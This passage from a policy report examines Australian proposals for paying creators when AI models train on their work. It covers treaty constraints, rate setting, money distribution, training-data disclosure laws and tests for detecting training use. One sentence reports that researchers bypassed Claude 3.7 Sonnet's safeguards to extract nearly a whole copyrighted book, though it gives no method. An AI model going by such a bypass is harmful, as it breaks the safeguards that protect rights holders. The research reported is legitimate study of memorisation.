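Rod Sims, a former chair of the ACCC, criticised the quota and the fund in November. He said AI companies seemed unwilling to deal with their suppliers, even though they would have far fewer than a supermarket. His comparison, like the ABC's with its own contracts, applies to record labels and newspapers but not to owners nobody can identify.

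### Copyright Plus

UNSW announced the Copyright Plus framework on 28 October in *Copyright Plus proposes a fairer deal for creators* (2026), describing it as a way to help Australian creators "without turning back the clock on AI". Kathy Bowrey, a UNSW law professor, argued for it in *Artists need copyright plus in the age of AI*, published in Pearls and Irritations. Her essay is about who benefits from copyright and does not design a new licence.

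Bowrey accepts that AI companies owe copyright owners a licence, but objects that the owner is often a company. She cites the early gramophone firms, which recorded music without paying composers and later won a copyright of their own. They won it partly by pointing to the high fees they paid stars such as Nellie Melba, though most artists never got such terms. Bowrey expects AI to repeat the pattern, and notes that publishers now send Australian authors contracts that ask for rights in their image, voice and likeness.

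The other designs lack protection for artists who don't own the copyright in their work. If a record label owns a session singer's recordings, the label decides whether to opt out and receives the licence fee. The singer still has moral rights, which protect her credit and the integrity of the work whoever owns the copyright, but Bowrey thinks AI remixes of a licensed recording probably won't infringe them. Copyright Plus would therefore add protection for artists outside copyright law, though the essay doesn't specify what an artist could refuse or who would pay her. That makes it hard to compare with the licences, but it could be combined with any of them.

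### What opting out involves

An opt-out gives creators control only if they know about it, can use it, and can make it apply wherever their work appears. The easiest method is a robots.txt file, which lists the parts of a website that crawlers should not visit, but it doesn't cover copies on other sites. A registry of individual works covers those copies, but somebody has to register each work, and developers must then recognise copies that have been cropped or renamed.

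If Australia tells creators to "digitally protect" their work, it will have to say exactly what counts, as a German case under European law shows. The photographer Robert Kneschke objected when the non-profit LAION included one of his pictures in an AI dataset. The agency that displayed the picture had banned automated downloading in its written terms. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeal court ruled against him, partly because it did not accept that a ban in ordinary language had been machine-readable when LAION collected the picture in 2021.

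Screenrights considers digital opt-outs from scraping ineffective, and says AI companies routinely take material from news sites despite obvious technical barriers. It prefers to let owners opt out of a particular licence by notifying the collecting society. In Sweden and Norway, owners do not always have to opt out themselves. Some extended licences there exclude a work if there is special reason to assume that its owner objects, so a band that had publicly vowed never to license its music for AI would not need to opt out formally. One Norwegian licence also excludes any work that the author has licensed directly.

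These rules help people whose objections are well known. Most creators will do nothing, whatever they think, so the default will apply to them. More than a third of Screenrights' respondents would refuse to license their work to AI developers, yet owners have withdrawn only a small fraction of the books in the Norwegian library. That may be because Norwegian authors are happy to have old books read again, or because many have never heard that they could object. A low opt-out rate in Australia would be just as hard to interpret.

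Late opt-outs are also a problem, because a developer can't delete a film from a finished model the way the Norwegian library deletes a scan. Screenrights would leave the handling of late opt-outs to regulations and to each contract.

### India's mandatory licence

India has gone furthest with a statutory licence for AI. In December 2025, a working paper from its Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed that developers could train on any copyrighted work they had lawfully accessed, and that owners could not refuse. Developers would owe royalties once they made money from their systems. They would pay a single central body, which would share the money among owners who had registered their works. Creators who did not register could miss out on payment, though their works could still be used for training.

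The Digital Creators Coalition (2026) says India has not moved forward with the proposal after "overwhelming opposition" from the US government, the creative industries and the technology sector. The coalition is itself an opponent, but its account of who objected is believable, because the plan would have stopped creators from refusing use of their work and made technology companies pay for it. The coalition quotes Nasscom, the Indian technology association, in defence of voluntary licensing. But Nasscom had dissented from the working paper and wanted a text and data mining exception, so its opposition is weak evidence that it supports creators' right to refuse.

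The European Parliament also opposes a global training licence in exchange for a flat-rate payment, according to *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026), a comparison of policy documents. The Parliament does want a way to pay creators for past uses.

### Two letters to the Prime Minister

International rights holders had already proposed an alternative to Anthony Albanese in July. IMPF's *International and Australian Rightsholder Letter to Prime Minister* (2026), which APRA AMCOS and the ABC signed, asked him to build only on prior consent and voluntary licensing. After the leak, the objections relied more on legal arguments.

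The letter of 19 October has more than 60 signatories, including record labels, publishers, news organisations and photographers from several continents. They called the fund and the quota a text and data mining exception "in all but name". They warned that companies would use Australia to launder infringement from all over the world, and that the fund would be too small to pay everyone affected. In their view, the proposals would clearly violate the Berne Convention, two other copyright and trade treaties, and the Australia–United States Free Trade Agreement.

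In its letter of 2 November, the Digital Creators Coalition repeated the treaty objections and added that a fund for Australians would by itself breach the free trade agreement. It warned that Australia would be isolated, because Chile, Colombia, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had all considered weakening copyright for AI training and decided against it. It also said that paid schemes that replace the right to refuse had no precedent in AI. That is a fair point about AI, but the schools' licence has replaced that right for decades.

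The best replies are in documents that supporters wrote before the letters. Good Ancestors made the same point as the companies about owners nobody can identify. It also argued that if training went to another country, Australian creators would get little or no money and no opt-out. This is a good answer to the charge that the government is solving a problem that does not exist, but it depends on training moving to Australia.

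Screenrights has the stronger answer on control. Under its version of extended licensing, owners can refuse, large studios can keep making their own deals, and developers can't use anything until they agree to the terms. The letters' complaint about forfeited rights applies much more to the fund and the quota. The letter writers might still object to making creators opt out. Neither Screenrights nor Good Ancestors offers a detailed answer on the treaties.

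### The three-step test

The Berne Convention for the Protection of Literary and Artistic Works, the main international copyright treaty, gives authors the exclusive right to authorise copying. Article 9(2) lets a country permit copying without the author's consent if all three conditions are met: the permission is limited to "certain special cases", the copying does not conflict with "a normal exploitation of the work", and it does not "unreasonably prejudice the legitimate interests of the author". The TRIPS Agreement, which binds members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), applies a similar test to copyright exceptions in general.

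The Berne Convention specifically allows compulsory licences for broadcasting and for recording music. It has no such provision for copying books into a dataset, so a statutory licence for commercial training would have to pass the convention's three-step test.

The leading interpretation of "certain special cases" comes from a WTO panel in 2000, which said that an exception must be clearly defined and narrow. The European Communities had complained about an American law that let many bars, restaurants and shops play music from radio and television without paying. The panel found that this exception was too broad because it covered most eating and drinking places and nearly half of all shops.

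A licence for AI training would be easy enough to define. Only a few companies train large models, but the licence would cover nearly every published work in a category, so whether it is narrow depends on whether one counts users or works. Supporters could point out that the schools' licence also covers a broad range of works for a narrow purpose. But commercial training is a much less confined purpose than teaching, so the AI licence might well not qualify as narrow.

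The next condition is harder to meet. The panel asked whether the permitted use would compete with the ways owners normally make money from the right, including ways likely to become important. HarperCollins and News Corp have already sold AI licences. A statutory licence that let a developer use the same books and articles without the owner's agreement would compete directly with those sales. The conflict is much weaker for old forum posts, which nobody licenses.

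Fair payment can help a law meet the third condition of the test, but not the second. When countries adopted the test at Stockholm in 1967, the conference report used photocopying as an example. It said that making a rather large number of copies for use in industry might not unreasonably prejudice authors if the law gave them equitable remuneration, but that copying on a scale that conflicted with normal exploitation was not permitted at all.

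A statutory licence covering all published work would probably breach the convention, however generous the fee. A licence limited to works that owners do not offer for AI licensing would have a reasonable chance of complying. The fund and the quota look weaker than a statutory licence because they could leave some owners unpaid for works that are used.

Extended licensing is easier to defend, since an owner can refuse and the society can hold out for better terms. However, Article 5(2) of the convention says that authors' enjoyment and exercise of their rights may not depend on any formality, and having to file an opt-out looks like one. The rule protects foreign authors, so Australia could impose more formalities on its own. The Nordic countries belong to the convention and have long run such schemes, and a 2019 European Union directive expressly allows them with safeguards. But in *Soulier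 and Doke* (2016) the European Union's highest court rejected a French scheme for out-of-print books because it did not ensure that each author was told about it. The ruling does not bind Australia, but it suggests that a newspaper advertisement would be a weak basis for licensing a foreign novelist's work.

### The free trade agreement and the Constitution

Article 17.4.10 of the Australia–United States Free Trade Agreement repeats the three-step test. The agreement also requires each country to give authors a right over temporary copies, which makes it harder to argue that training falls outside the treaty just because the computer discards the text afterwards.

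The national treatment rule poses a more specific risk for a fund. Article 17.1.6 requires Australia to treat Americans no less favourably than its own nationals in protecting copyright and in any benefits derived from it. A permit that let only Australians opt out would plainly treat American authors worse, and paying only Australians from the fund raises the same issue. Good Ancestors could reply that the Public Lending Right already pays only Australians, and that its fund would be a government support programme with no legal link to the permit. But the permit would remove a right that American authors now have, while the Public Lending Right replaces no such right, because Australian copyright law does not let authors stop libraries from lending their books. The reply would be hard to sustain if the government presented the fund as compensation for the permit.

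A novelist could not enforce these treaty obligations herself, because Australian courts apply the Copyright Act even where it conflicts with a treaty, and only a government can bring a case under the trade agreement or at the WTO. The US government would have to decide whether to challenge a scheme that some of its own largest AI companies want. A country that loses a case can also keep its law. After losing, the United States never repealed the exemption for bars and shops, and paid US$3.3 million to cover three years of European losses.

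Foreign owners might do better with a challenge under the Australian Constitution's "just terms" rule on acquiring property, a possibility Sims raised, according to Australasian Lawyer. A statutory licence with a fee set by the Copyright Tribunal should be fairly safe from such a challenge, since owners would receive independently assessed compensation, but a quota that gave an owner nothing would be much easier to attack.

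The government could cite *Australian Tape Manufacturers Association v Commonwealth* (1993). The case concerned a 1989 law that legalised the home taping of music and put a royalty on blank tapes, to be shared among copyright owners. A majority of the High Court held that letting people tape at home did not acquire the owners' property. But that law let the general public make copies, whereas an AI permit would give a commercial advantage to a handful of companies.

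The tape scheme still failed because the majority decided that the royalty was really a tax, and the Constitution requires a law imposing a tax to deal with nothing else. A compulsory AI fund could fail for the same reason if Parliament put the charge and the new copyright rules in one bill. Good Ancestors' fee might avoid this problem because it could be treated as the price of a permit. If a court called it a tax, imposing it through a separate Act would solve the problem.

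## Setting the price and dividing the money

A law that made AI companies pay for training would need a formula for the charge, someone to set the rate, and a way to share out the money. Australia already has all three for the copying of text and images in schools, universities and government offices, which together pay about A$100 million a year. Much of that system could carry over to AI, but it has never been used to measure how much a single book contributes to a model trained on millions of them.

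### What to charge for

The simplest charge is a fee per work. A company that trained on 200,000 books at A$50 each would owe A$10 million. This method rewards owners with many titles and pays as much for a picture book as for a 900-page history, so an author could earn more by publishing a long book in three parts. The company could cut its bill by leaving out works it didn't much want, or by disputing the count, since a poetry collection might count as one work or sixty. It could also train on text generated by an older model that had trained on the books, and say that it had copied none of them.

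A fee based on volume avoids the argument about what counts as one work. The rate could be per word for text and per hour for music and film. But a volume fee rewards length, so a poet's life's work might earn less than one fantasy novel, and a long podcast would earn more than a three-minute song. A company could lower its fee by removing duplicates and padding before training. If the law counted each text only once, the company could also train on the same text several times for no extra charge.

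If AI companies paid creators a share of revenue, payments would rise with a model's earnings, and a start-up that earned nothing would pay nothing. But the revenue can be hard to identify. A chatbot subscription has a clear price, but a company that builds the same model into its search engine or office software can credit most of the income to the other product. It can also book Australian sales through a foreign subsidiary. A charge per user would be harder to disguise, and Australia already has some charges per head. Each year, schools pay a flat A$13 per student, however much teachers copy, and governments pay A$7.30 per employee, according to Copyright Agency's *Annual Report for Parliament* (2026).

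A levy on training costs might take 2 per cent of what a company spends on computing for each model. Auditors can check spending more easily than the contents of a dataset. But the levy would be unrelated to the use of creative work. A company that trained on weather records would pay as much as one that spent the same amount training on novels, and a company would save nothing by leaving novels out. The levy would also reward efficient engineering, because a company that trained the same model on the same books at half the cost would pay half as much. A developer with its own chips could reduce its levy by charging itself a low price for them. If the levy applied only to training in Australia, a developer could avoid it by training in Texas.

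Fees charged per work or by volume follow the use of creative material most closely, but calculating them requires knowing what is in the dataset. The revenue share and the levy can be calculated from company accounts alone, but they don't determine who should get the money.

### Who sets the rate

The two sides can negotiate a price. Copyright Agency and the schools agreed on the A$13 rate in 2023 and later extended it to December 2026. The rate is about 0.06 per cent of public funding per student. The prospect of a Copyright Tribunal ruling makes it harder for either side to hold out for an extreme price.

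Parliament or a minister could fix the rate instead. When an Australian artwork is resold, the artist is often entitled to 5 per cent of the price, a rate Parliament set in law. Fixing a rate this way is quick and predictable, and it suits a small scheme that collected A$1.5 million in 2024–25. A minister setting a price for AI training would face much heavier lobbying, from companies offering data centres and from famous creators.

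The Copyright Tribunal of Australia is slower but has to give reasons. Its method is clearest in *Copyright Agency Limited v University of Adelaide* (2022), a dispute over what 39 universities should pay for copying from 2019. Copyright Agency wanted to start from the A$32.5 million the two sides had agreed for 2017–18. The universities wanted to start from page rates the Tribunal had set in 1999, and they proposed A$10 million, a cut of 69 per cent. Justice Perram chose the universities' method but still arrived at more than A$32.5 million.

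He began with paper copies, for which the 1999 rates were 4 cents a page for ordinary copying and 5 cents for course packs (bound readings for students). He combined these into a rate of 4.5 cents, which came to 7.6 cents in 2019 after inflation. The universities made about 36.2 million paper copies that year, worth A$2.75 million at that rate.

Digital copies made up 90 per cent of the use, and the Tribunal had never set a rate for them. Perram thought a digital reading list was worth more than a course pack because students could search it, carry it anywhere and keep it. He set a rate of 5.5 cents a page in 1999 money, or 9.3 cents in 2019. The agency wanted payment for every student enrolled in a course, while the universities proposed counting only 20 per cent because many students never open the readings. Perram agreed that many don't, but he held that the universities also benefited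 from having the works available, and he settled on 75 per cent. That made 244.3 million pages, worth A$22.72 million.

The two amounts totalled A$25.47 million. Perram raised this by "judicial estimation", an informed judgement used where the evidence gives no exact figure, to allow for collection costs and for some copying that the page rates valued poorly. He again followed the universities' approach. They had rounded their own A$7.24 million up to A$10 million, and a similar proportional increase on A$25.47 million gives about A$35 million. Copyright Agency (2022) told its members that the final fee for 2019 was A$35.1 million, charged per student and indexed to inflation.

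The universities appealed, and in February 2023 the two sides settled on a lower fee. According to Universities Australia, it is A$31 million a year for 2019 to 2022, falling to A$27.5 million for 2025 and 2026. The agency had brought the case in 2018, and an AI company can train several generations of models in the time it took to settle. Some of the money had been held in escrow since 2019.

A dispute over AI training would start with the same search for a comparable price, but the available prices are poor guides. Perram gave the A$32.5 million little weight because the two sides had agreed on it largely to stay out of the Tribunal, and had said expressly that it did not reflect the value of the copying. A licence that a record label signs to end a lawsuit has the same weakness. Perram also put a value on having a work available even if nobody opens it, which is more encouraging for creators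 because an AI company would probably argue that it should pay only for works that visibly shape its answers. He left open whether a fee could depend on the user's profits, so legislators who want a revenue share should write it into the law.

The Tribunal doesn't always favour creators. In October 2021 it found that the licences Copyright Agency had proposed for two media monitoring companies, Isentia and Meltwater, were unreasonable, and gave the companies the terms they wanted with very few changes (Webb and Teng, 2022, *Copyright licensing 01*). The agency argued in the Federal Court of Australia that its agreements with publishers limited what the Tribunal could impose, but it lost (*Copyright Agency Limited v Isentia Pty Ltd*, 2022). Those licences were voluntary, so if a society licensed AI training for its members, the Tribunal could set a price those members would never have accepted.

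### Running costs and the usual ways to share

In 2024–25 Copyright Agency had revenue of A$133.0 million. It paid A$20.2 million in running costs from licence fees and allocated A$113 million, some of it collected the year before, to more than 27,000 recipients. Copyright Agency says that for most licences it deducted 14.9 per cent for costs in the year to September 2026, down from 16.5 per cent a year earlier, plus up to 1.5 per cent for a cultural grants fund. Of the A$6.90 million in government fees, A$5.77 million was left for copyright owners.

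A larger scheme would not necessarily be cheaper to run. The music society APRA AMCOS collects about four times as much, but its costs were still 15.07 per cent of revenue in 2024–25, according to its *Annual Transparency Report*. Parliament could make AI companies pay the costs on top of the royalties, as American law requires of music streaming services. The MLC, the society that handles those royalties, says in its *Annual Report 2025* that it distributes them "at no cost to its Members".

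The cheapest way to decide who gets the money is to pay whoever registers. Copyright Agency pays only its members, who numbered 41,825 in June 2025, although joining is free and new members can receive money for past use. In 2024–25 it tracked down 208 people, mostly authors, who joined and collected nearly A$316,000, or about A$1,500 each, that they would otherwise have missed. Registration favours people who know about the scheme and keep good records, so publishers generally benefit more than poets.

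Sampling estimates total use from a small part of it. Copyright Agency used to survey what teachers copied in a sample of schools, but the surveys stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and have not resumed. For its 2026 payments, the agency still used survey data from 2019 and early 2020, along with questionnaires teachers had completed since (Copyright Agency, 2026). A book that teachers copied heavily in 2025 could easily be missing from both, so the agency also adds new educational titles. It keeps an indemnity fund too, partly for copyright owners who can show that a school outside the sample copied their work.

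A sample of AI use might be easier to collect, because computers can keep logs. An auditor could draw a million random passages from a dataset and identify their owners. For retrieval, the auditor could use the log of pages consulted. Both methods require access that companies do not currently give.

Equal shares require only a list of works, with no evidence of use. They are cheap to calculate and hard to manipulate except by adding titles to the list. But a forgotten manual earns as much as a novel that thousands of people ask a chatbot about. Weighting shares by use corrects this, but it concentrates the money and costs more to calculate. Copyright Agency (2026) combines the two methods for its annual business licence, paying titles an equal base rate, and five times that rate where it has evidence of use.

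### Measuring a work's influence

The most appealing method would be to pay for each work according to its influence on the model. To measure that influence, a developer could train one model on every work and another on all but one song, then compare how readily the two produce a given piece of music. The difference is the omitted song's contribution. Doing this for three million works would take three million extra training runs, so researchers try to estimate the result from the original model, an approach called training data attribution.

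Influence functions calculate how the finished model's numbers would have shifted if one work had counted slightly less. Other methods borrow from game theory and average a work's contribution over many combinations of works. A third kind follows the training run and records how each example changed the model. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) describes all three among the main approaches to data attribution.

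The estimates are not yet good enough to base payments on. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (October 2026), a paper on music, finds them too unreliable to support a claim that a particular work contributed to a particular output. The only way to check an estimate is to retrain the model without the work, which is rarely practical for a large model. A songwriter who thought the estimate for her work was too low would have no affordable way to prove it.

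A few training examples can rank as the most influential for almost everything a model produces. If one user asked for a country ballad and another for techno, the owners of the same few recordings might receive part of both payments. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (2026) splits each influence score into influence on the whole model, on a group of similar outputs, and on one output alone. Across several music models and attribution methods, the two broader kinds of influence were never negligible. A fund could perhaps pay a flat fee for those two kinds and royalties for the third, but it would then have to rely on three estimates instead of one.

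Duplicates can also distort measures of influence. A famous song may appear in a dataset hundreds of times. Removing one copy changes almost nothing, so the song's measured influence can be close to zero, and an obscure B-side that appears once may score higher.

Tying money to the scores would also give people a reason to manipulate them. Research on attribution has rarely considered this, according to *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*. A label could release recordings designed to score well, and a company that ran the measurements could choose a method that favoured the works it had licensed cheaply. *Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs* (2026) objects that such payment rules are incentive-incompatible, meaning that people can do better by gaming them than by behaving honestly.

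*Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) introduces a faster technique but advises caution in using attribution estimates to allocate compensation. *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026) concludes that royalties are the better contract when a music platform can measure a creator's contribution precisely, and that a fixed fee is better when the measurement is noisy. It finds audio attribution too noisy for royalties even across whole catalogues, which are easier to measure than single songs. Musicians with highly recognisable styles lose most from the lack of a good measure because they would gain most from royalties.

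Creators could still be paid for training. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* points out that if a developer disclosed which works it had used, compensation for that use could be considered separately from the works' influence. A fund could pay for a work's presence in the dataset and weight the payment by something anyone can check, such as length. This would be cruder than attribution, but creators could dispute the result.

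### Creators, publishers and people nobody can find

Copyright Agency encourages publishers to register the share of a book's earnings that their contracts promise to freelance writers and illustrators, so that it can pay these creators directly. The registered shares vary widely. Among 12,894 titles, creators received exactly half of the money for 29 per cent and all of it for 15 per cent, usually because the rights had returned to them. They received less than 30 per cent of the money for 24 per cent of the titles, though in many of those cases the publisher's own staff had written part of the book or the freelancers had taken a larger upfront fee.

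Most of the money for books copied in schools goes to books with no registered split between publishers and creators. In 2024–25 the agency allocated A$22.5 million to these books, and it does not know how much of that publishers passed on. It allocated another A$16.7 million to books with a registered split, and writers and illustrators got A$7.5 million of that. Parliament could fix a minimum share for creators, or require publishers to register the split before they receive anything.

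Some copyright owners are dead, untraceable or unaware that they are owed money. In June 2025 Copyright Agency held A$7.85 million in allocated but unpaid money, more than half of it for people who weren't members. It must keep money from statutory licences for at least four years. After that, it currently puts the money into annual payments to artists and writers, so a fee owed to a novelist it can't find may go to another who applied.

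Little money reaches that stage. In the latest figures, the agency gave up on about 1.3 per cent of an earlier year's statutory allocations. The share may well be higher for AI training, because textbooks carry their publishers' names, while forum posts often carry no real name. A fund could keep unclaimed money for longer, spend it on grants, or return it to the companies, though returning it would give them a reason to hope that nobody came forward.

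### What Anthropic paid American authors

Anthropic's US$1.5 billion *Bartz* settlement is the largest available example of dividing an AI company's money among authors. The court approved the settlement in July and set the lawyers' fees at US$100 million, according to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026).

Every book receives the same amount, whatever its length or sales. Unclaimed books do not reduce the fund, so each claimed book gets more when fewer are claimed. But owners claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 eligible books, or 91.3 per cent, and in *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) Writer Beware expected any increase on the estimated US$3,000 a book to be modest. Claim rates in American class actions are typically around 10 per cent. The high rate here suggests that authors will register for money when the sum is worthwhile and there is a searchable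 list of titles.

The first payments were due in the week of 23 November, at US$2,203.56 a book, about 70 per cent of the total for each book, according to Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. That implies a full payment of just under US$3,150. Anthropic's stock market listing the week before required it to pay the rest of the fund within 30 days. Claimants who disagree about how to split a book's payment will be paid later, and a court-appointed special master will decide the disputes they can't resolve.

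For most trade and university press books, the default is an even split between author and publisher, but an author who has all the rights back receives the full amount. The payment is the same for each book, so the total depends on how many titles an author or publisher has. An author with one title would get about US$1,500, while Writer Beware calculates that Bloomsbury, with 14,087 titles, could receive roughly US$21 million.

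The settlement is a weak guide to what training should cost, because it paid for Anthropic's pirated copies and not for the training itself. The amount reflected the risk of a trial with damages of up to US$150,000 a work, and some authors thought US$1.5 billion was far too little compared with that maximum. According to the Authors Guild, the court replied that a multi-billion-dollar verdict would also have been risky for the authors, because judges have questioned whether such large awards are constitutional.

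### An invented A$100 million fund

In an example with invented figures, AI companies pay A$100 million into an Australian fund, running costs take 10 per cent, and the remaining A$90 million is divided among three million works. The novelist has written four novels, the large publisher has 15,000 titles, and publishers split every payment equally with their authors.

In an equal division, each work earns A$30. The novelist's books earn A$120, of which she keeps A$60. The publisher's list earns A$450,000, of which it keeps A$225,000.

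Suppose the money is divided by use, and the companies' logs record one use each of 500,000 works, ten uses each of 100,000, and no use of the other 2.4 million. Each of the 1.5 million uses then earns A$60. One of the novelist's books was used once and the others not at all. The publisher has 6,000 titles used once, 3,000 used ten times and 6,000 unused. The table also shows a compromise modelled on Copyright Agency's business licence, in which any work with recorded use earns five times the base rate.

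| Division | Unused work | Work used once | Work used ten times | Novelist keeps | Publisher keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | A$30 | A$30 | A$30 | A$60 | A$225,000 |
| Five times the base rate for used works | A$16.67 | A$83.33 | A$83.33 | A$67 | A$425,000 |
| In proportion to use | Nothing | A$60 | A$600 | A$30 | A$1,080,000 |

Dividing the money in proportion to use halves the novelist's payment and increases the publisher's nearly fivefold, because the publisher owns a disproportionate share of popular books. A novelist whose single book was used ten times would keep A$300, so the method rewards individual success. The compromise gives this novelist slightly more than equal shares would, though most writers with no recorded use would receive less.

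No formula makes the typical payment large. Paying US$3,000 for each of three million works would cost US$9 billion, so the novelist can't expect anything like the *Bartz* cheque from a fund of this size. The 10 per cent for costs is optimistic, since it allows only A$3.33 per work to identify the owner, check the claim and send the money. At Copyright Agency's 14.9 per cent, the equal share would fall to A$28.37. If the fund also had to cover web pages and photographs, bringing the total to 300 million works, each would earn 30 cents. One of the agency's reasons for leaving money unpaid is that an owner is due less than A$10 in total, and a photographer would need 34 pictures in the dataset to pass that mark.

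## Disclosure of training data and penalties for not paying

A photographer who suspects that an AI company trained on her pictures can't bill or sue it without evidence of copying, and nearly all of that evidence is on the company's computers. IT Brief Australia quoted Dean Ormston of APRA AMCOS as saying that AI companies "know exactly what they've used" and should have to disclose it, because otherwise copyright owners can't enforce their rights or negotiate licences. Companies do know which files they used, but they may not know which works those files contain, since a page saved from a forum can include somebody's poem with no title or name.

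Australian courts can help a little. Under rule 7.23 of the Federal Court Rules, a person who reasonably believes they may have a claim can ask the court to order the other side to hand over documents that would help them decide whether to sue. A record label with a chatbot transcript full of its lyrics could apply. A photographer with only a suspicion would have to pay a lawyer to apply and would probably fail.

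The committee recommended transparency about training data, but Bansal doesn't specify what companies would have to publish. How much detail they had to publish would determine whether the recommendation helped anyone get paid.

| What the company discloses | What a creator can do with it |
|---|---|
| A general description, such as "publicly available web pages" | Almost nothing |
| The datasets and main websites it used | Make an informed guess, and look herself up in any dataset that is open to the public |
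| A yes or no when an owner asks about a particular work | Claim payment for that work, or sue |
| A searchable record of works, with the date and source of each copy | Find works she had not thought to ask about, check her share of a fund, and see whether a copy was pirated |

A list of training sources can help creators find out whether their work was used. In early 2023 Meta named Books3, a collection of more than 180,000 pirated books, in its paper on the first Llama model. Authors sued that July, and in September The Atlantic put a searchable version of the collection online, so writers could check whether it included their books. In its paper on the next Llama model, Meta described the training data only as "a new mix of publicly available online data". A company that discloses more gives more people grounds to sue, so a disclosure rule needs a penalty that makes not disclosing cost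 the company more than the lawsuits would.

A searchable record is harder to build. Books have ISBNs and commercial recordings have similar codes, but most photographs have no such code, so the owner would have to upload a picture and let software look for matches.

### The European summary

Since August 2025, Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. They must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, published in July 2025. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* explains that the summary is mandatory, unlike the voluntary code of practice for AI companies that the Commission released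 the same month.

A company must name the large public datasets it used, describe its crawlers and say when they ran. It must also list the top 10 per cent of the web domains it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each. Smaller companies list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A company must disclose that it has licensing deals with rights holders, but it doesn't have to name the rights holders. It reports the amount of text only in very wide bands, one of which runs from a billion to ten trillion tokens (the short fragments into which developers split text).

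The lawyers Scannell, Moore and Keaveny called this "transparency in aggregate rather than precision in detail" in *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* (2025). The list will probably include a newspaper's domain but not a poet's small website. Even when a domain is listed, the list doesn't show which pages the company copied.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

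Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released major models in late 2025 with only brief descriptions of their data, far less detailed than the template calls for. Companies have since published more summaries. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, by AIAL, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, graded 38 of the 39 summaries the group had found. Most got a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness, and the group accused most companies of treating disclosure as a formality. Its later *GPAI Training Transparency* covers 80 summaries, but still finds them vague, incomplete and hard to access. Citing the news site Euractiv, it adds that the Commission's AI Office is investigating whether companies have complied.

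Even finding the summaries takes work, because each company publishes its own and there is no central register. In *EU AI Act*, Maynard had to build a dataset of them by hand.

### California's law

California's Assembly Bill 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems, free or paid, that have been released since the start of 2022 and that Californians can use. The developer must post a high-level summary of its training data on its website, including the sources or owners of the datasets, roughly how many items they contain, and when it collected the data. It must also disclose whether the data includes copyrighted material and whether it bought or licensed any of the data.

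The question about copyright is of little use, because the answer is yes for any large model. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published statements that describe broad categories such as public web pages, licensed data and material from users, but a novelist could not use them to find out whether her own book was in the training data.

The California law has no penalty of its own. Lawyers expect the state's attorney general to rely on its general statute against unfair business practices, which allows civil penalties of up to US$2,500 per violation. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the law just before it took effect, arguing that the law would force it to give away trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case, largely because xAI had described its secrets only in general terms.

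The European rule is better for creators because it produces a list of websites and carries serious fines, but neither law would identify the people a fund should pay.

### Testing a model from outside

Creators who get no answer from a company can test its model using a method computer scientists call membership inference. Training makes a model better at predicting the text it trained on, so a tester can feed it passages from a novel and measure how much probability it gives to each actual next word. If it predicts the novel much better than similar books it cannot have trained on, it may have trained on the novel.

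The method works badly on large models. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested five versions on models whose training data was public. They measured how often each version ranked a training text above an unseen one. Chance would give 50 per cent, and most scores were below 60 per cent. A large model usually sees a text only once or a few times, so each text has little effect on it, and unseen texts often share phrases with seen ones.

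Some tests scored better because the texts the model had not seen were often newer than those it had, so a mention of a recent event was enough to identify them. Das, Zhang and Tramèr showed in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) that programs which never looked at the model could outscore the published tests.

Another approach is to quiz the model. Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o real paragraphs from paywalled technical books, each mixed with three paraphrases, and asked it to pick the original. GPT-4o scored 82 per cent on the same scale. This is fairly good evidence that the model had seen some of the books, but the sample was only 34 books, and one of the researchers founded the company that publishes them.

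Pooling many texts from one owner also makes it easier to detect whether a model trained on them. In *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), Maini, Jia and colleagues combined weak signals from hundreds of passages and distinguished training data from unseen data with no false positives. However, the owner needs very similar text that the model has never seen. A newspaper might have unpublished drafts, but most novelists don't have enough.

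Even a small error rate produces many errors when a fund has to check many works. Suppose a company trained on 100,000 of a million Australian works, and a test detects 30 per cent of those works and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. The test would flag 30,000 works correctly and 45,000 wrongly, so most of the payments would go to people whose works the company had not used.

Getting a model to recite a passage is much stronger evidence, because a model would not produce three pages of a novel by chance. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce 50-token passages at least half the time. The figure was only 0.13 per cent for *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, who was suing Meta over its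 use of his books.

Commercial chatbots have memorised famous books too. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly all of the same Harry Potter book after the researchers bypassed its safeguards, while GPT-4.1 produced only about 4 per cent. A company may have trained on a book even if a test extracts little of it, because a model can train on a book without memorising it, and a company can block long quotations. Even a test that extracts most of a book doesn't show which copy the company used or where the company made that copy. These tests can't replace disclosure, but they may be good enough to persuade a judge to order it.

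### The companies' objections

AI companies say their choice of data is a trade secret, which is partly true. A rival would learn something from the proportions of code, fiction and scientific papers in a dataset, and more from how a company filters out bad text. But a list of titles reveals neither, and everyone in the industry already assumes that competitors have used novels. The trade secret objection is strongest for unusual sources that a company paid to find.

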